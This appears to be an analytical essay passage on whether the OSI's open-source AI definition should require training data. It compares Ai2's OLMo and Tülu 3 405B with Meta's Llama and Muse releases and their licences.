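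The OSI replies that nobody programs a model the way people program Linux. A model acquires its abilities during training, often unpredictably, and even its developer may struggle to repeat the process. Researchers who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data. The OSI adds that the software definition never required developers to guarantee that others could rebuild a program exactly. It argues that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a "niche" of systems that developers can train on open data alone, and would shut out medicine, where the law often prevents hospitals from sharing records. Organisations that want a stricter standard can add their own requirements to the OSAID, as the Digital Public Goods Alliance does with the software definition.

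The medical example is the OSI's best argument. Schneier answered that such models could be called open-weight instead. The hospital would lose only a label, but its model would then be in the same category as gpt-oss, even though the hospital had released all the model's code and a full description of its data, and OpenAI published neither for gpt-oss.

The OSI is less convincing when it relies on its volunteers. It says they found training code and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a system, and that later reviews confirmed this. But about 30 people voted, and the reviews tested which systems met the draft, not what someone needs to modify a system. In its answers, the OSI also counts "all legally shareable data used in the training process" as part of the preferred form. That concedes a good deal to the critics, who argue that the data belongs there.

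### Whether OLMo shows that a data requirement is practical

At the launch, Bdeir warned against insisting on a gold standard "that will not actually be met by any model builder". If the standard is publishing the training data, she was wrong, because Ai2 had already done so for OLMo, as had EleutherAI for Pythia and LLM360 for its models. The OSI could have required published data and still had the real examples its board had asked for.

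OLMo does not show that it is practical to train only on data that everyone may lawfully reuse, because Dolma does not clearly meet that standard. A project led by EleutherAI provides better evidence. In June 2025 it released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, along with 7-billion-parameter models trained on it that performed about as well as the 2023 Llama models of that size. The stricter standard is therefore achievable for small models, but they lag by roughly two years, which a commercial developer would find hard to accept.

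OLMo does not help much with the hospital case either. Ai2 trains on text from the public web, and its success with that text is no evidence about fields where the useful data is confidential.

The OSI's answers suggest a compromise in which developers would have to publish whatever data they lawfully can and describe the rest. This would admit the hospital and exclude a company that keeps shareable data private for commercial reasons. The rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders cannot easily check what a company is free to share, and a company that doesn't want to publish its data can usually get legal advice against doing so.

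### The definition two years on

The OSI now uses Olmo to promote its definition. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, which it published in September 2026, calls Olmo open-source AI and describes a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. The OSI says the study was possible only because Olmo is open source, but the researchers used the full dataset and the checkpoints. The example supports Ai2's standard more than the OSI's, because a developer could meet the OSAID with final weights and a good description of its data, and its model would be far less useful for such work.

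Few prominent developers meet even the weaker standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the OSI asks for. The figure needs care because the "OSI definition" printed beside it is the ten-point software definition, which has no rule about training data. The report's introduction also praises a Swiss national model for releasing its weights, data and training code, so fuller releases are possible even if the best-known developers choose not to make them. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, but that this doesn't mean they meet the OSAID.

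OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) goes further and concludes that the definition "did not gain support". That conclusion is too sweeping, since Mozilla, EleutherAI and others endorsed the definition. OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, considers the meaning of open source in AI unresolved and prefers to measure openness component by component. It also observes that people have moved from saying "open source" models to saying "open weight" ones. If that continues, developers will have less reason to seek the OSI's label.

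On 21 October 2026 the OSI held the first of its Open Source AI Salon meetings in Raleigh, North Carolina, to examine the definition's impact and how to apply it in practice. In November the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) described the series as a discussion of the definition's future. On 1 December the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) reported on a talk about the state of open-source AI by Gabriel Toscano, who holds the OSI's fellowship on the subject. The definition is still at version 1.0. Kühn had predicted that the OSI would find it nearly impossible to tighten the rules once people relied on them, but so far few large developers rely on them.

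## Why Ai2 says Llama is not open source

Much of the argument over the OSI's definition was about Llama, the family of language models that Meta began releasing in early 2023. Meta published the weights under its own licence, kept the training data secret and called the models open source. By August 2024 people had downloaded the models more than 300 million times, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*. Many developers therefore probably first heard the term "open-source AI" as Meta used it.

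### What people at Ai2 have said

Ali Farhadi, then Ai2's chief executive, told The Economist of the Llama models, "We love them, we celebrate them, we cherish them." He called them a step in the right direction, but "just not open source". The magazine did not print his reasons, but it quoted him right after noting that Ai2 discloses far more about OLMo than Meta does about Llama, so he was probably objecting to what Meta withheld, not to its licence.

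Ai2's published position, *More than open*, similarly holds that "Open weights alone aren't enough" and that true openness requires access to data, weights and code. It does not discuss licences, and it mentions Llama only as an open-weight model that Olmo competes with. Farhadi judged Llama more directly, but he did so in an interview, not in a formal policy.

Nathan Lambert's criticism, in his newsletter Interconnects, is more detailed. In March 2024 he admitted that he had repeated Meta's description of Llama 2 as an "open-source LLM" until Stella Biderman of EleutherAI corrected him. He thought technical people had become more careful since then, but policymakers still did not see the difference clearly enough. He also believed Meta had stopped calling Llama open source and now said only "open". If it had, it was insisting on "open source" again five months later.

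### What the licence forbids

Critics object to Llama's licence and to its secret training data, and the two objections are independent. The OSI objected to the licence in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, more than a year before there was a definition of open-source AI. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI left open whether "open source" could apply to a language model at all, but argued that Meta's terms would in any case break the two rules against discrimination in the definition of open-source software.

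Meta's terms have varied between versions of Llama. The main restrictions are these:

- Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when a model comes out need separate permission from Meta.
- An acceptable use policy rules out certain purposes, including some work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure.
- Llama 2's licence did not let people use the model's output to improve any other large language model.
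- Anyone who builds a new model on Llama must put "Llama" in its name and pass it on under the same licence, as Air Street Press' *The cathedral and the bazaar* points out.
- Llama 4's terms exclude use in the EU, possibly because of new regulation there, as Gabriel Toscano of Duke University said in a talk that the OSI published in *State of the Source at ATO 2025*.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objects to Meta's user limit on principle, even though it affects only a handful of companies. Under an open-source licence, nobody has to ask the developer whether a use is acceptable, and the developer does not have to predict which uses will turn out well. Linux ended up in medical devices and rockets this way. The OSI even objects to a condition that users obey the law, since laws conflict between countries and can be unjust.

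The rule on outputs mattered more to researchers, who often train one model on text generated by another. Lambert noticed that a licence binds only the people who accept it, so someone who downloads a dataset that another person made with Llama 2 may not be bound by the rule. He expected Meta to drop the rule, and it did so with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that the name of any model trained on the outputs begins with "Llama".

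Other developers impose similar limits. Toscano cited a licence for Alibaba's Qwen with a threshold of 100 million users, and acceptable use policies for DeepSeek and Grok, which the companies often keep on a separate web page and can change later. He examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and found that nearly 60% of those labelled "open" had no licence at all. Users cannot easily tell what they may do with those models, which is arguably worse than Llama's restrictions.

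### Which objection does the work

One way to separate the two objections is to imagine that Meta had fixed one problem and left the other.

| Imagined release | Under the OSI's definition | Under Ai2's published standard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama as Meta released it | Fails on licence and on data | Open-weight |
| Llama under Apache 2.0, still without data or training code | Fails on data and code | Open-weight |
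| Llama with its data, code and checkpoints, under its present licence | Fails on licence | Meets the list as written |
| Llama under Apache 2.0, with its code and a full description of its data | Passes | Open-weight |

Meta's later release of Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, was much like the one in the second row. The model has 30 billion parameters and runs on a personal computer. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) described the release as "open sourcing the model weights" under Apache 2.0. No Llama licence was as permissive. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* reports that the user threshold, the acceptable use policy and the conditions on redistribution have all gone. But The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* notes that users do not get everything that went into making the model. Ai2 would presumably welcome the weights and ask for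 the data, as it did with OpenAI's gpt-oss, which had the same licence.

The third row is harder to settle. Ai2's lists for fully open models leave out the licence, so a Llama with public data and a 700-million-user limit could satisfy them, but Lambert's "openly trained" category would exclude it. Ai2 launched OLMo as "truly open-source" while the Dolma dataset was still under its restrictive first licence, which suggests that Ai2 did not then think every part of a release had to be free of use restrictions. The parallel with Llama is imperfect because those restrictions were on the data, not the model.

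The OSI can reject Llama on the licence alone, while Ai2's case rests mainly on the data. The two organisations agree that Llama is not open source, but they would disagree about the release in the last row. If Meta removed the restrictions from its licence, published its training code and described its data thoroughly, it could call Llama open source with the OSI's support. Ai2 would still class the model as open-weight, and if it wanted to deny that the model was open source, it would have to argue against the OSI as well as Meta.

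### Meta's defence

Meta objects to treating openness as a yes-or-no matter. It argues that a spectrum of openness suits large language models better because they are so costly and complex, and that there is no single agreed definition of open-source AI. It also told The Economist that only a few models met the OSI's definition and that none of those was state of the art.

Each of these points has some merit. Lambert and Mozilla, neither of them an apologist for Meta, have also described openness as a matter of degree, and the OSI had only a draft definition when Meta made its case in August 2024. A spectrum less clearly justifies calling Llama "open source". If openness comes in degrees, a company can say how open its model is, and "open-weight" does that more exactly than "open source". The spectrum argument supports giving Meta credit for what it released, as Farhadi did.

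The AI Alliance, a coalition that Meta and IBM launched in 2023, offers a more developed version of the defence. Its proposed practical baseline for an open-source model consists of the weights, the source code needed to run them, a permissive licence and documentation. It lists Llama, OLMo, IBM's Granite and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. The Alliance places training data, training code and checkpoints under what it calls open science. It encourages developers to release them, but does not consider them strictly necessary for using, adapting or sharing a model.

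This is close to Ai2's own distinction under different names, and it fits what most users do. The Alliance can cite more than a billion downloads of Llama and tens of thousands of variants made by others, nearly all without the training data. However, Llama does not clearly meet the baseline, which requires a permissive licence. Llama's licence has a user limit and an acceptable use policy, so it is not permissive in the usual sense. Muse Glimmer fits the baseline better than any Llama model does.

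The Alliance also warns that a strict definition could discourage companies from releasing their best models, especially if regulators adopt it, and could leave a few large firms in control of the technology. Lambert also took this risk seriously, writing in Interconnects that open models might be financially impossible to sustain in their current form without rich organisations such as Meta, and that a definition Meta disliked would spread slowly.

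Meta's recent behaviour gives the warning only limited support. It released no open model for more than a year, then released one under Apache 2.0, its most permissive licence yet. Futurum Group thinks Meta chose that licence partly to respond to developers who had grown sceptical of what it meant by "open". Futurum also argues that Meta gave up almost no revenue by publishing a model of that size, because it makes its money from advertising. Commercial reasons like these probably matter more to Meta than whether the OSI approves of its terminology.

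### Whether the compliant models are good enough

Meta's claim about performance still holds in late 2026. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model on 1 September was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Olmo is far below that level. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote that, without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Olmo, as a Western model, must have been behind all of those Chinese models.

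Size explains part of the gap. Meta's largest open-weight model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, while the largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion. But even for smaller models, Ai2 claims only that Olmo is better than other fully open models and competitive with "open-weight models like Llama 3.1 8B", which Meta released in 2024.

Olmo's weaker performance does not show that openness held it back. Publishing data after training does not change the model, so Meta could have released the data for Llama 3.1 and had exactly the same model. Openness does have drawbacks. Rivals could copy the data, copyright holders could find their work in it, and a developer that plans to publish may avoid useful text. Ai2 also has far less money for computing than Meta. Nobody has separated these effects, and comparing Olmo with the leading models cannot do so.

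Performance also doesn't determine whether a label is accurate, though it does affect whether the label is useful. A business that needs one of the strongest models learns little from a category that contains none of them. This is the best reason to have a recognised term for models like Llama, and "open-weight" already serves that purpose.

### Tülu 3 405B, Ai2's model built on Llama

Ai2 has released models that would fail its own test. It made Tülu 3 405B, released in January 2025, by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), Ai2 called the model the first application of "fully open post-training recipes" to the largest open-weight models.

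The post-training had three main stages. Ai2 first fine-tuned the base model on example prompts and answers. It then trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when an automatic check finds its answer to a problem correct. Ai2 ran this last stage on 256 GPUs, using only maths problems, and stopped when it ran short of computing power, although the maths results were still improving.

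Meta had post-trained the same base model to make Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, which allows a fairly direct comparison. On Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B* model card, Tülu averages 80.7 across the benchmarks, Meta's version 79.0, DeepSeek V3 75.9 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 81.6. Without the safety tests, Tülu's lead over DeepSeek shrinks to 80.0 against 79.0. Ai2 ran these evaluations itself, but they are good evidence that a developer can publish its whole post-training recipe and still match companies that keep theirs private.

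They are also evidence for Meta's side of the argument. Ai2 could work at this scale because Meta had paid for the base model and given it away. But the missing training data limits what anyone can learn from the result. The last stage raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3. Outsiders can inspect the problems Ai2 trained on, but they cannot check whether Llama's training text already included the test questions. Ai2 acknowledges that it does not know the size or composition of that text.

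Ai2 mostly limited its claim of full openness to the part of Tülu it had made. It told The Letter Two (*Ai2’s Tulu 3 405B Pushes Open-Weight AI Forward*, 2025) that publishing the data and settings "makes the post-training of it fully open". Its model card described Tülu as one step towards fully open-source models like OLMo, which implies that Tülu was not yet one. Others dropped this qualification. For example, a post on the OSI's discussion forum, *Ai2 releases Tülu 3, a fully open-source model*, suggested that Tülu "seems to adhere to the OSAID". It quoted Hanna Hajishirzi as saying "We don't leverage any closed datasets", which can be true only of the data Ai2 added.

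The forum post is wrong for two reasons. Nobody outside Meta can give the account of Llama's training data that the definition requires, and the OSI has not approved Llama's licence. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Tülu* (2026) largely agrees. It praises the documentation of the fine-tuning but calls the base model "irrevocably closed". "Irrevocably" is a little strong, since Meta could still publish the data, though Ai2 cannot.

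Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 paper, had already written in Interconnects in August 2024 that under the draft definition, a fine-tuned model could not be open source if its base model was not. He thought this rule was reasonable. It also covers image models that depend on a separately trained visual component. By that standard, Tülu 3 405B is an open-weight model with fully open post-training.

Because Ai2 built Tülu 3 405B from Llama's weights, it also had to release the model under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence. Anyone who would need Meta's permission to use Llama therefore needs it to use Tülu too. The model's name on Hugging Face is Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B, although Ai2 calls it "Tülu 3 405B" in its announcement. Further terms from Google and Alibaba apply because Ai2's post-training data includes text generated by other companies' models.

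That last detail raises a question that Lambert applied beyond Llama, which is how to classify a model trained on another model's outputs. He argued that even if Google published the pretraining data for Gemma, the model should not count as open source unless Google also released the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data from its proprietary Muse Spark models, so Muse Glimmer would fail the same test. A strict version of the rule would also be awkward for Ai2, because its openly published Tülu data includes outputs from models that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

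### What Meta releases now

Meta appears to be retiring Llama, and its main models are now called Muse. On 15 October 2026 it released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" throughout and never "open source". *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping its stronger model, Muse Wonder, proprietary for security and performance reasons.

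The larger model does not have Muse Glimmer's free licence. Lambert found nearly every restriction he had criticised in recent years in the larger model's licence. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse", and companies whose whole business makes more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy it. In his view, the acceptable use policy makes the model "extremely not open-source" by the standards of open-source software. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether people can safely train other models on them. He expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

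Meta has not entirely dropped the older term, "open source". Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside Muse Glimmer in August, and The Nightly counted at least 16 references to open source in it. In the essay, he asks the US government to remove regulatory obstacles to open-source models, so the broader term is still politically useful to the company. The press also uses the terms inconsistently. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) uses "open-weight" in its headline and "open-source" in its opening sentence for the same release.
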